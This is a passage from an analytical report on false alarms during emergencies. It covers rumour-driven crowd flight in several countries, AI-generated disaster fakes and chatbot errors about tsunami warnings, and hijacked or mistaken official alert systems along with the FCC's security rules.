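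A government seismology institute issued a tsunami alert at a level that told people to stay off the coast and be watchful. Some radio listeners did not know that it wasn't an order to evacuate, according to Inquirer's *Overcoming panic*. *Tsunami alert causes panic* (Sorote, 2012) reported that hundreds of people ran, some of them only because others were running, and that traffic came almost to a standstill. Thousands more from one inland district moved to higher ground, the district's captain said in *Tsunami warning triggers panic* (2012).

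Reports disagree about how the rumour started. Some witnesses blamed men on motorcycles, and the Inquirer's editorial traced it to a shop worker whose wife had phoned to say water was seeping into their house. In the version that became local legend, a father was shouting for his lost daughter, Chona Mae, and people misheard her name as "tsunami". The newspaper column *Chona Mae* (2012) repeats that story and lists the damage as sprained ankles, bruised knees, dented vehicles and unpaid restaurant bills.

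Newspapers called this panic, and many people were terrified. But safety officials advise going uphill after strong shaking near a coast, and the minor injuries suggest that few runners trampled one another. Ron Anudin, a call-centre worker who was at lunch when the screaming began, told Rappler that he and his friends ran to the provincial capitol together. The crowd outside a police office calmed down when an officer announced through a loudspeaker that the alarm was false.

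A second Philippine case that year shows how a real warning can make a false one more believable. After a strong earthquake, people on the island of Siargao evacuated under an official tsunami alert and went home when the authorities lifted it. Less than 12 hours later, text messages claimed that a tsunami would strike at exactly 2 a.m., and many residents fled uphill again, according to MindaNews' *Hoax text info sends Siargao folks fleeing to higher grounds* (2012). The false-alarm effect predicts that they would have been less likely to respond after the official alert came to nothing.

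In August 2012, text messages and word of mouth warned migrants from India's north-east living in Bangalore, in southern India, that Muslims would attack them around the end of Ramadan, in revenge for recent violence in the north-eastern state of Assam. Fighting there between Bodos and Muslims had killed dozens of people, and attackers had already assaulted north-easterners in the city of Pune. The threatened massacre did not happen, but about 30,000 people left Bangalore over several days, according to press estimates. They crowded the main station, and the railways ran extra trains to take them home. The government restricted bulk text messages across the country.

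A large part of the community fled out of fear, but people who queue for a ticket and travel for two days with their friends have not lost control of themselves. Leaving was also a reasonable precaution for someone who had a home to go to and little reason to expect protection. The episode still caused lost wages, interrupted studies and lasting distrust.

The deadliest case happened in Baghdad on 31 August 2005, when huge crowds of Shia pilgrims were walking to the Kadhimiya shrine. Mortar fire had killed several people near the shrine that morning. On a bridge over the Tigris, a rumour spread that a suicide bomber was in the crowd. People surged, the railings gave way, and more than 950 died, some in the river and many in the crush.

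This is the false alarm most likely to have caused panic in the strict sense, if any did. The pilgrims were confined on a bridge with blocked or narrow exits, and the supposed bomber was among them. These conditions closely match the ones Quarantelli and Dynes described. But a crush that dense would have killed people however they behaved, and some victims may never have heard the rumour. Othman al-Obeidi, a young Sunni from the other side of the river, pulled several pilgrims out of the water before he drowned.

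### Ten years of false alarms in Britain

A list of famous cases leaves out the false alarms in which little happened. In *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022) partly avoided this problem by searching a decade of British news. They used 626 articles to identify 126 false alarms in crowded places, and found clear reports of groups running in only 26. They then coded 124 video clips and 250 articles about those 26.

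Running caused 19 reported injuries in the decade, 16 of them on the afternoon of 24 November 2017, when hundreds of people fled along Oxford Street in London after a noisy argument between two men at an Underground station. Armed police searched the area and stood down after 90 minutes. The ambulance service took nine people to hospital.

Even in the 26 cases where groups ran, some people walked, filmed or went to see what was wrong. Barr and colleagues found pushing or trampling in fewer than half of these cases. News articles mentioned screaming and pushing more often than the videos showed them. This suggests press reports overstate disorder, although a short clip can miss the worst moment.

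False alarms were more common after some real attacks. Ten of the 26 incidents in which people ran were in 2017, the year of deadly terrorist attacks in London and Manchester, and one was in a Manchester shopping centre the day after the bombing of the city's arena. False alarms also rose in 2015, after Islamist attacks in France, but not after Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Barr and colleagues suggest that people in Britain saw the French attacks as aimed at people like themselves, though they call this speculation. With so few years of data, any effect of the attacks is hard to separate from other changes, such as the official advice from 2015 to run from an armed attacker.

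Their review probably exaggerates how often people run. Journalists are more likely to report an alarm when a crowd flees, so many quieter alarms must be missing from the review. On the other hand, Britain had no case like Turin in 2017, when a crowd fled in a relatively enclosed square and three people died of their injuries.

### How the cases compare

These patterns come from a small number of past events, most of them well known because something dramatic happened. We can't use them to estimate how likely a particular false alarm is to make people run.

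| Case | Supposed danger | Recent real events | Time to a public correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1938 | Martians in New Jersey | War scare in Europe | During the broadcast |
| Quito, 1949 | Martians just outside the city | None that the reports mention | During the broadcast |
| Georgia, 2010 | Russian troops nearing the capital | Invasion 19 months earlier | The same evening |
| Cebu, 2012 | Sea entering the city | Deadly earthquake that day | Within hours |
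| Bangalore, 2012 | Attacks within days | Killings in Assam, assaults elsewhere | Repeated denials over several days |
| Baghdad, 2005 | Bomber in the crowd | Mortar attack that morning | None in time |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Missile due within minutes | North Korean missile tests | 12 minutes online, 38 by phone |

On Oxford Street and the Baghdad bridge, where people thought the danger was almost upon them and had little time to check, some ran within moments. Listeners far from New Jersey in 1938 mostly rang relatives to ask if they were safe. But there was no mass exodus in Hawaii, even though an attack would have been minutes away if the warning had been true.

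Having somewhere to go may explain part of the difference. People in Cebu could run to the hills, and the migrants in Bangalore could take trains home. People in Hawaii could not outrun a nuclear missile, and many did not know of a shelter. That fits Quarantelli's view that people flee only when they see some chance of escape. But the alert also told people to take shelter, so those who stayed indoors may have been following instructions.

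Recent real events are the best-supported influence on how people respond, because Barr and colleagues could follow them over ten years. In Hawaii, 36 people in Gissing and Avci's study mentioned tension with North Korea as a reason for believing the alert. But repeated alarms can make people harder to frighten. Northern Ireland had more than 300 hoax bomb alerts a year in 2010 and 2011, yet the British search found only one relevant false alarm there. Barr and colleagues suggest that people, or newspapers, had become used to the hoaxes.

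Early corrections seem to help, but their effect depends on whether people hear and believe them. A loudspeaker announcement calmed people on a street in Cebu, but corrections posted on Twitter did not stop anxiety from rising in Hawaii. In Baghdad nobody could have corrected the rumour before the crush began. In Quito the correction ended people's fear of Martians, but the crowd then burned down the radio station.

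## Whether AI changes how emergency rumours spread

The crowds in Cebu, Bangalore and Baghdad ran because of rumours that involved no AI. AI could still make such episodes more common if it caused false stories to start more often, spread further or convince more people. Researchers had learned a good deal about all three before AI could generate images from text.

### Why people pass on rumours

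In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour about a subject depends on its importance to people multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. They multiplied the two because a rumour needs both. People don't spread stories about things that don't matter to them, and they don't need rumours about things they can see for themselves. Both importance and ambiguity are high in the first hours after an earthquake, when people on the coast want to know whether a tsunami is coming and those who could tell them may have no power or phone signal. The rule is only approximate, and the psychologist Ralph Rosnow later found that anxiety predicted the spread of rumours better than importance did.

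The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani argued in *Improvised News* (1966) that rumours form when people who can't get enough news from the press or officials pool what they know and build the most plausible account they can. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024), a paper on how disinformation exploits this process, notes that rumours often offer an explanation that connects scattered facts. A false rumour can therefore spread because it seems to explain what people have seen.

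After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, a false story spread on Twitter that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the race. Kate Starbird, who studies crisis communication at the University of Washington, collected tweets about it with her team. About 90,000 repeated the story and about 2,000 corrected it. The story was close to the truth, because the bombs had killed an eight-year-old boy who was watching. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), a study of Twitter conversations about nine news events, found that users tended to support a rumour while it was unverified, whether or not it later proved true.

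People spread false reports and fake pictures without AI when Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012. One Twitter user posted that the floor of the New York Stock Exchange was under three feet of water, and CNN repeated the claim on air before the exchange denied it. *Faking Sandy*, a 2013 paper by Aditi Gupta and colleagues, identified 10,350 tweets containing fake pictures of the storm. About 86% of them were retweets, and 30 users accounted for 90% of those retweets. There were already plenty of fake pictures, and how far they spread depended mostly on a few people with large audiences.

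### Supply against demand

People who expect AI to make emergency rumours worse argue that realistic fakes are now easy to make, so there will be more of them, some will reach more people, and more viewers will believe them.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that misinformation was never limited by a shortage of false stories. Such stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small, active group of people who tended to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views consumed most of them. People's attention is also limited, so a new fake mostly competes with other fakes for the same viewers.

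They make a similar argument about quality. Photo-editing software could produce convincing pictures long before generative AI, and journalists struggled more with real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. AI can also improve reliable reporting. Because people see far more reliable than misleading content, they calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content for misinformation to benefit more overall.

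Later evidence from politics has supported the sceptics. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that people had predicted. But this may not hold for emergency rumours, because someone who hears that a dam has burst may have only minutes to decide what to do, while voters have months and often have settled loyalties.

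The sceptics' reasoning may also apply less well to emergencies. They argue that more misinformation matters only if demand is going unmet, and Shibutani's theory is that a disaster leaves people without the news they need. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets, and accepted that AI might do more harm elsewhere. Even so, AI adds little if an old clip with a false caption meets people's demand for news just as well.

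### The best-known fakes

Six episodes since 2022 have become standard examples of AI-made disaster content. In half of them the makers remain mostly or wholly unidentified.

| Episode | What the AI fakes showed | Who made them | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shizuoka, Japan, September 2022 | A flooded town seen from the air | One Twitter user, who admitted it | Unclear |
| Hurricane Helene, US, autumn 2024 | A girl and a puppy in floodwater | Unknown | Unknown, though others used it for politics |
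| Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica, October 2025 | The storm from above, and scenes of damage | Mostly unidentified accounts | Probably views |
| Venezuelan earthquakes, June 2026 | Collapsed buildings and invented survivors | Mostly ordinary users, according to local fact-checkers | Attention, politics and possibly fraud |
| Floods and typhoons, China, July 2026 | A wrecked shop, escaped crocodiles | Individuals, some of whom police identified | Attention and followers |
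| Invented storms, US, September 2026 | Weather maps of individual states | Unidentified Facebook accounts | Going viral |

The Shizuoka pictures appeared during a typhoon that flooded parts of the prefecture. The user made them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released the month before, and thousands of people shared them. Twitter was not yet sharing advertising revenue with its users, so the poster can't have made them for that money.

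The Express Tribune's *Deepfake images of Hurricane Helene disrupt relief efforts, fuels misinformation* (2024) reported that the girl in the Helene picture had an extra finger and that the colours of the puppy's muzzle didn't match. Fraudsters attached AI-made images of the disaster to phishing links and bogus appeals for donations. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, left the picture of the girl online after learning that it might not be real, and wrote that its origin didn't matter because it represented what survivors were going through. A more realistic fake would have made no difference to people who felt as she did.

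By the time Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica, people could generate video almost as easily as pictures. The news agency AFP found dozens of fake clips, many of them with the watermark of OpenAI's video generator, Sora. One widely viewed clip appeared to show the hurricane from above. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, judged that the clip had little potential to cause harm, because people who believed it had no means or reason to act on it harmfully. The hurricane was real, so a viewer in Britain who believed the clip was misled only about the footage.

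### Posting disasters for a living

Many of the people behind these posts are engagement farming, which means posting striking content, true or false, to earn views, followers or advertising money. *TikTok disaster accounts use Texas flood fakes to boost engagement*, by the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checkers, describes accounts devoted to disaster footage from around the world, whose owners wanted likes, comments and followers and cared little whether a clip was true. After floods in Texas in July 2025, some of these accounts mixed apparently real scenes with old clips. One clip, of a river bursting over a barrier, had circulated in 2024 as footage from China.

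AI lets such accounts produce footage as well as collect it. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025), from a Philippine fact-checking group, traced fake videos of the July 2025 Pacific tsunami to channels that regularly uploaded AI-made material. The group also found that Facebook users had posted, for advertising and engagement farming, AI pictures that exaggerated that month's floods in Taiwan. The Egyptian news site Al Manassa explains that someone in Brazil can now produce Arabic-language videos about supposed events in Dubai and reach millions of people in the Middle East. Platforms pay for views, so a false video can earn as much as a true one.

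This motive partly supports the sceptics. Engagement farmers post about what people are already following, so they usually add false scenes to a real disaster after it has begun. Viewers may overestimate the damage, but they rarely come to believe in a danger that doesn't exist.

The American weather posts of September 2026 are an exception. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) found Facebook posts that warned of a severe storm in a single state, with an AI-made radar map and a list of local cities. One map of Indiana showed what looked like a hurricane. Another post warned Floridians, though forecasters were not expecting a hurricane there at the time. The wording hardly varied except for the state and city names. The posts gave no date for the storm, so the warnings did not expire.

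AI probably increased the number of fake storm maps, since few local weather enthusiasts would have drawn them by hand for dozens of states. Its effect on the public is much less clear. Lead Stories did not report that anyone had evacuated or bought supplies. Many of the posts told readers to follow local weather updates, which would have shown no such storm. A more likely harm is that some readers would grow tired of weather warnings on Facebook, but nobody has measured this.

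Other people make fake images for reasons other than money. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a hobbyist posted an AI image of the arrest within 20 minutes of Donald Trump's announcement, according to The Independent. Benjamin Dubow of the Center for European Policy Analysis told the newspaper that such images appeared as social media users tried to fill an information void. This closely matches Shibutani's account of rumour as improvised news, except that the news here included a fabricated image.

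### Venezuela, where news was scarce

If AI fakes do more harm where reliable news is scarce, the effect should have been visible in Venezuela. On 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck the country's north 39 seconds apart. A month later the authorities had reported more than 5,500 deaths, according to the UN refugee agency's *Terremotos en Venezuela* (ACNUR, 2026). The government had blocked dozens of independent news sites, and internet providers had restricted access to X since August 2024, though some providers began to restore access to X after the earthquakes.

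The Venezuelan fact-checking organisation Cazadores de Fake News called the result the largest wave of false information it had ever documented. Its *Denying is not fact-checking* (2026) attributes most of the false information to ordinary people and finds no proof of a coordinated campaign. Some users shared stories that confirmed their low opinion of the government, and others invented stories hoping to weaken it. Fraudsters exploited vague official announcements about aid.

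*La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela* (Navarro Sorolla, 2026) reported AI-generated building collapses and casualties for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE within two days of the earthquakes. The Peruvian newspaper La República later debunked a picture of a mother said to have kept three children alive under rubble for 11 days by breastfeeding them (Colos, 2026, *Es falsa la imagen de una madre que mantuvo con vida*) and one of a baby said to have been rescued after 12 days (Colos, 2026, *Es falsa la imagen de un bebé rescatado tras 12 días*). These two pictures could give false hope to families of the missing, but they gave no one a reason to flee.

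Another fake image showed a hotel partly collapsed. Sanchez Bustamante (2026), in *Es falsa la imagen que muestra el supuesto derrumbe parcial*, reported that the hotel's representatives told La República the building was undamaged. They also said that whoever made the image wanted only to alarm people, but they were guessing at the motive.

Old footage was at least as prominent. Of the five false claims examined in PolitiFact's *Fact-checking 5 videos that falsely depict scenes from Venezuela's earthquakes* (Briceño, 2026), two involved buildings that collapsed in Turkey in 2023, one in an earthquake and the other in a demolition. A third used a video of a mother shielding her child that had been online since 2025, and a fourth falsely announced the rescue of a missing boy. The fifth showed laser beams crossing the sky, supposedly moments before the earthquake. Lead Stories (2026) linked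 this clip to a TikTok account that had posted 130 videos of pink lasers over populated areas since February. The videos showed a night sky, but the earthquakes struck in daylight.

Some clips are both old and probably artificial. Fact Crescendo's *Multiple Viral Videos Falsely Linked to the Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026) traced a clip of two apartment towers falling almost together, which social media users had already presented as earthquake damage in California in 2024 and in Alaska in 2025. A detection program rated it 80.3% likely to contain AI-generated content, which is not proof. People can recycle such clips for years, just as they recycle real footage. Full Fact's *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* found that four of the ten clips in a compilation about the 2025 tsunami were AI-made and older than the tsunami.

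The false story that did make people flee in Venezuela was a report of a tsunami alert. Residents of La Guaira, the coastal state that the earthquakes hit hardest, spread it among themselves, and people began moving in desperation. They stopped only after local fact-checkers and the authorities refuted it. Cazadores de Fake News does not mention AI playing any part or say how many people moved. Social media users also passed off footage of Japan's 2011 tsunami as a wave in Venezuela, but there is no evidence that this clip caused the movement. After two very strong earthquakes near a coast, people didn't need a video to take the rumour seriously. The same kind of flight happened in Cebu in 2012, before AI image generators were available.

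### Floods and typhoons in China

In July 2026, Chinese officials said that people were making fake flood and storm videos to gain followers, according to Haberler's *Çin'de sahte AI felaket videoları endişesi* (2026), a Turkish news report. A man surnamed Di faked typhoon damage with little effort. He photographed an electronics shop in Nanjing, used an AI tool to make it look wrecked, and posted that a typhoon had torn it apart overnight. He wanted attention, and the police punished him.

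Qianlong's *AI合成、旧视频拼接！这些灾害新闻全是假的* (2026), an official round-up of debunked rumours, lists this case with four others, none of which it attributes to AI. One person made up eight tornado deaths in a written post, and another reused an old flood video from another region. A third reposted a video claiming that low-flying dragonflies and migrating ants before a typhoon meant the end of the world. The last rumour was that a power company had cut off electricity on a whim, when it had done so to protect people in flooded areas.

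After floods in the southern city of Hengzhou let hundreds of snakes escape from a breeding farm, fake videos showed crocodiles entering a river, Outlook India reported, citing the BBC. Outlook India also reported that videos falsely claiming widespread power cuts led to panic buying of emergency supplies in some cases. This is one of the few reports that link AI-era fakes to something people did. But it includes no sales figures or number of buyers, and people had other reasons to buy emergency supplies during a typhoon season.

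### How much of the false content is AI

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of false emergency content made with AI, because nobody can list all the false content. The best available figure covers one organisation's fact-checks on all subjects. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that 24% of the fact-checks Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 involved confirmed or suspected use of AI, compared with 8% a year earlier.

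That increase is large, but the 24% includes many uncertain cases. Of the study's 112 AI-related items, the fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in 33 and almost certain in 13. Counting only those 46 would lower the share to about 10%, though some of the uncertain cases must also have involved AI. Full Fact also chooses what to check partly by how widely people have shared a claim and whether it could teach readers something, so its figures may overstate how common AI is among all false posts.

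Only 15 of the 112 items concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies, while 71 concerned politics. The researchers judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases mainly because too few people believed the claim. Twenty-two items had at least a million views, and more than half of these had little or no potential for harm. The researchers based these judgements on a model of how false claims cause harm and did not observe what viewers did. The judgements still give some support to the view that people do not necessarily believe or act on a claim that spreads widely.

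Checks of single disasters usually find AI images mixed with real footage from elsewhere. After floods on the border of Nepal and China in August 2026, Nicholas (2026), in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, found AI images circulating beside real footage of floods in other countries. AAP FactCheck's *Internet awash with fake AI footage of Texas floods* found that a compilation about the 2025 floods combined AI clips with real scenes from Beijing. Fact-checkers pick the most viral examples, so their cases can't be used to estimate what share of misleading footage is made with AI. They do show that AI had not replaced old footage by the summer of 2026.

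### Spotting fakes, and the limits of labels

People are poor at telling AI images from photographs. Researchers at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and reported in 2025 that players were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and worst with natural and urban landscapes, which matters for emergencies because most disaster fakes show places. However, the quiz gave no context, whereas someone who sees a picture of their own high street can check it by looking outside. The quiz also used images from older generators than those available now.

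Visible faults are becoming a less dependable sign that something was made with AI. Glitches such as extra fingers helped Full Fact identify 68 of its 112 items, but its staff see them less often than they did three years ago. Detection software also has weaknesses. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation, examined a clip said to show destruction in Venezuela, which had drawn more than 5.5 million views in a single X post. A program rated it 97.2% likely to be AI-generated or a deepfake, but the fact-checkers thought it might have come from a video game. The program was probably right that the scene wasn't real, but it may have been wrong about how the clip was made.

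Emergency services that search social media for people in trouble face a harder problem, because text contains fewer clues. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested AI-text detectors on disaster posts in four versions: the original human text, the same text lightly proofread by AI, an AI-written post based on the same facts, and a more emotional version of the AI post. It concluded that filtering posts through such a detector would not make them trustworthy. Even a perfect detector could not establish whether a plea was genuine, because a trapped person might use AI to translate a real one, and the false pleas after the Noto earthquake did not require AI.

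In a 2024 experiment with nearly 5,000 British and American participants, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label saying "false". If the same holds for pictures, a label will discourage some people from believing a fake, but it will also make them doubt accurate material produced with AI, such as a translated evacuation notice.

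A label also helps only if it stays with the video when people repost it. In November 2026 Threads users shared a clip of huge waves hitting Gordon's Bay in South Africa as real. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that an earlier copy on TikTok carried that platform's AI label. Similarly, DW reported that the creator of an AI video about Venezuela in January 2026 had labelled it on TikTok, where it passed 13 million views, before other people presented it as real elsewhere. Some fakes carry no label. Researchers told TikTok about an AI video of the Brazilian city of Belém under water in 2025, but when TerraDaily (2025) reported on the case, the video was still online and did not disclose that it was AI-made.

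### When people ask a chatbot

Chatbots have added a new source of error, because people now ask them about emergencies in progress. On 29 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. Grok, the chatbot built into X, told some users that Hawaii's warning had been cancelled while it was still in force, and users complained of similar errors in Google's AI search summaries. Officials lowered the warnings within hours and the waves did less damage than feared, so the errors do not seem to have hurt anyone.

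Warnings are especially difficult for such systems because they can change within minutes and differ from one coast to the next. A chatbot that relies on a slightly old page, or on a cancellation for somewhere else, will give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. The mistake in Hawaii would have made anyone who believed it too calm, which is the opposite of what people who predict mass panic worry about.

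Chatbots can also present other people's fakes as real. After a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon, in eastern England, in November 2025, both Grok and the AI summaries in Google Lens, an image-search tool, wrongly identified fake images as showing the attack. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues classed the error as narrow, since the attack was real. Such an error could matter more if the emergency itself were invented. Someone who asks a chatbot about a suspicious picture probably believes it is an independent source, but it may be drawing on the same posts that spread the picture.

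Chatbots can correct people too. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 participants judged whether news items were real and discussed their answers with an AI system over a month. They did better with its help but got worse at judging new items without it. The study was small and did not involve emergencies, but it suggests that people who rely on a chatbot to check rumours may be less able to check them alone when the network goes down.

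### What AI has changed

The clearest change is that people can now make a picture of damage to a particular place quickly and without skill. They could already pass off old footage from Turkey as almost any collapsed building, but not as a named hotel in La Guaira or a shop in Nanjing. Someone skilled with photo-editing software could have faked either one before 2022, but few people had the skill and wanted to. The picture of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster may be another example, if AI made it. Fakes of particular places are the most likely to set off an inspection.

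AI has also made it easier to post images in the first minutes after an event, and to adapt one false warning for many states or languages. Engagement farmers already had an incentive to do this, but they used to depend on whatever footage they could find. For an ordinary viewer far away, there may be very little difference between recycled flood footage and generated footage.

There is much less evidence that AI has changed what makes people flee. In both La Guaira and Cebu, people near the sea fled after a strong earthquake because of something their neighbours told them. No study has yet measured whether people in a real emergency are more likely to believe or act on an AI fake than on an old clip with the same caption. An experiment could show one group a false claim with an AI image, another the same claim with recycled footage, and a third the claim alone. It could not reproduce the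 fear of an actual disaster, but it would address the dispute more directly than view counts do.

Chatbot errors may be harder to study than fake images. Fact-checkers can usually see a false post, so they can trace it and publish a correction. But if a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer about a tsunami, nobody else will know that it needs correcting unless that person shares it.

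## False alarms that come through official channels

People have some reason to wonder who made a flood video they see on TikTok, but few ask who is sounding a siren or sending an alert to every phone in the county. A false alarm through an official channel will probably get more people to act than a fake on social media, and the correction may have to come from the office that has just been wrong.

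Intruders, mistaken employees and faulty software have sent false alarms through real alert systems. People have also faked official notices without breaking into any system. In August 2026, an AI-made video of a military attack appeared on the US president's own account.

### Break-ins

On 11 February 2013, viewers of a television station in Great Falls, Montana, heard the emergency signal and then a voice announcing that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living. Hackers broadcast similar messages on stations in Michigan and New Mexico. Police in Great Falls received a handful of calls from people checking whether it was true. The hoax was too implausible to show how people would respond to a believable one.

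In 2020 intruders sent cable television subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, much more plausible false alerts about a "radiological hazard". The FCC's 2026 order on alert systems cites the episode as one of a series of attacks going back more than a decade, but does not describe how subscribers reacted.

Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, an intruder set off all 156 of Dallas's outdoor warning sirens, which residents associate with tornadoes. The sirens sounded on and off for about an hour and a half, until staff shut the system down. The city's 911 centre took about 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., and some callers waited up to six minutes for an answer. A city spokeswoman said people had asked whether Dallas was under attack.

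A siren carries no message, so calling was the obvious way to find out what was wrong. Most callers were milling, or looking for information before deciding what to do, and the main danger was to anyone with a real emergency who couldn't get through. The city also left the sirens off while it added safeguards, so for a time it could not have used them to warn of a real storm.

In November 2025 intruders took over the broadcasts of several American radio stations, including a sports station in Houston and the backup signal of a public radio affiliate in Richmond, Virginia. *FCC says hackers hijack US radio gear to send fake alerts, obscenities* (Satter and Vicens, 2025) described bogus emergency messages. The FCC's account lists emergency tones, promotional material and a song containing racial slurs, but no invented disaster. The agency wrote in June 2026 that successful attacks had continued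 into that year, but did not say how many.

The FCC warned in the same order that a false alert could cause "public panic". Its account of the hijackings covers what stations broadcast but not how listeners responded, so it is not evidence for or against that prediction. Most of these intruders seem to have wanted to joke, offend or advertise, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a hostile government would do with the same access.

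In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, hackers sent a false warning of a nuclear strike to some users of a privately run Israeli rocket-alert app. Israel's separate official warning service kept working, so users could check the alert against it.

AI is not known to have played a part in any of these break-ins. The FCC attributed those at American broadcasters mainly to poor basic security, and agreed with the television company Nexstar that ordinary precautions would easily have prevented them. AI models have become much better at finding security flaws, which could make break-ins more common, but could also help engineers find and fix the flaws first.

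### What regulators have repaired

Researchers and government agencies have repeatedly reported weaknesses in alert systems. The FCC's main response was the June 2026 order, which requires about 25,800 broadcasters and cable and satellite companies to use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and restrict who can manage their equipment remotely. The agency gave them 60 days from the rules' official publication to comply. It estimated the cost at no more than $26 million a year, or about $1,000 and ten hours of work for each company.

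The National Association of Broadcasters had wanted the FCC to contact the stations running old software instead of regulating every station. Small stations said they lacked the money and expertise. The FCC replied that attacks had continued despite the email it sent in 2020 and its public notices in 2022 and 2025. It also argued that intruders often prefer small stations because their security is weaker.

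A radio engineer told the FCC that station owners either didn't know about the risks or were betting that it would never enforce its rules. If the engineer is right, the new requirements will change little without inspections. The FCC has said that assessing thousands of stations one by one would be impractical, so it will probably learn of many failures only after something has gone wrong.

The most recent figure comes from the national test of October 2023, when about 23% of EAS units were running outdated software or were models that no longer received regular updates. An old unit isn't necessarily open to intruders, but the figure shows that a large minority of stations had neglected maintenance before the new rules required it.

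The FCC has proposed, but not yet adopted, a rule requiring stations to authenticate every alert before they transmit it. It abandoned a broader 2022 proposal after concluding that the costs outweighed the benefits. That proposal would have required companies to report break-ins to the agency and certify each year that they had a plan for managing security risks. It would also have required mobile carriers to take steps to make sure that phones displayed only valid alerts. As a result, the public still has no reliable count of how often break-ins happen.

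The new rules don't cover phone alerts. An advisory group identified several theoretical risks to WEA in 2016, but the FCC knows of no successful attack of the kinds it described. Emergency agencies in New York State, Washington State and Sonoma County, California, were among those who asked for stronger protection. The FCC replied that the benefits looked small because there had been no successful attacks. The lack of known attacks is reasonable evidence that none has succeeded, because a false alert on thousands of phones would be hard to miss. It is weaker evidence that none will succeed in future, since a system can go a long time without an attack and still be worth attacking.

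Security failures can also block real warnings. Clint Osborn, then interim director of the District of Columbia's emergency agency, told an FCC meeting in 2023 that losing the ability to send alerts would be one of the most damaging effects of a cyberattack. People who never receive a tornado warning can't check it or take shelter, so a blocked alert could easily lead to more deaths than a false one.

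### Mistakes by staff and software

Officials have accidentally sent false alarms to more people's phones than any known intruder has. The false missile alert in Hawaii went to the whole state, and a mistaken warning in California went to even more people. On 9 January 2025, while deadly wildfires burned around Los Angeles, the county meant to send an evacuation warning to people near a new fire, but the warning went to the entire county, home to nearly 10 million people.

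The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but more mistaken alerts followed over the next day. Kevin McGowan, the county's emergency director, apologised and urged residents not to switch off alerts on their phones. Officials blamed a technical fault and moved to the state's warning system.

This was close to the situation in which people predict mass panic. The warning was official, fires really were destroying neighbourhoods, and millions of people received it at once. Many residents were frightened and confused, but nothing like a mass exodus from the county followed. Part of the reason may be that the alert was a warning to prepare, not an order to leave at once. People far from any fire could also see that there was no smoke nearby.

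Sending alerts to the wrong place is a persistent problem. The FCC wrote that outdated exceptions to its accuracy rules often cause phones to receive alerts meant for somewhere else, and it has proposed removing those exceptions. These alerts are usually accurate for the area they were meant for, so they aren't false alerts, but people who receive one by mistake may not be able to tell that it doesn't apply to them.

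Earthquake warnings fail in another way, because computers send them before anyone has time to check them. At two in the morning on 14 February 2025, Google's alert service for Android phones woke people in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and elsewhere in Brazil with a false earthquake warning. Google apologised and switched the service off in the country. The service was Google's and not the government's, but few of the people it woke would have thought about the difference.

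The US Geological Survey made a similar error on 4 December 2025, when its automated system issued a warning about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received the warning. No earthquake had occurred, and the agency withdrew the alert. Obeying a false earthquake warning is much less disruptive than obeying a false evacuation order, because the advice is to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on for a few seconds.

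Sirens also went off by accident on the Hawaiian islands of Oahu and Maui during police training in September 2019, less than two years after the false missile alert.

Broadcasters sometimes play emergency tones for effect when there is no danger. In 2023 more than 500 public radio stations carried a programme containing them, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *American Public Media Settles With FCC Over False EAS Tones* (2026). The distributor's parent company agreed to pay $86,400. The law firm Pillsbury's newsletter, *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025), reported a $244,952 penalty against a multinational media company for misusing real or simulated tones. The FCC calls this a threat to public safety. People who often hear the tones for no reason may stop paying attention to them, though research on tornado warnings is divided on whether false alarms have that effect.

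### Which happens more often

There is no complete public record of either mistakes or break-ins, but the known cases differ by channel.

| Channel | Break-ins | Mistakes and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Phone warnings | None reported on WEA; a private Israeli app in 2023 | Hawaii in 2018; Los Angeles County, Brazil and Nevada in 2025 |
| Radio and television | US television stations in 2013; a cable company in 2020; radio stations in 2025 and 2026 | Tones without an emergency on more than 500 stations in 2023 |
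| Outdoor sirens | Dallas in 2017 | Oahu and Maui in 2019 |

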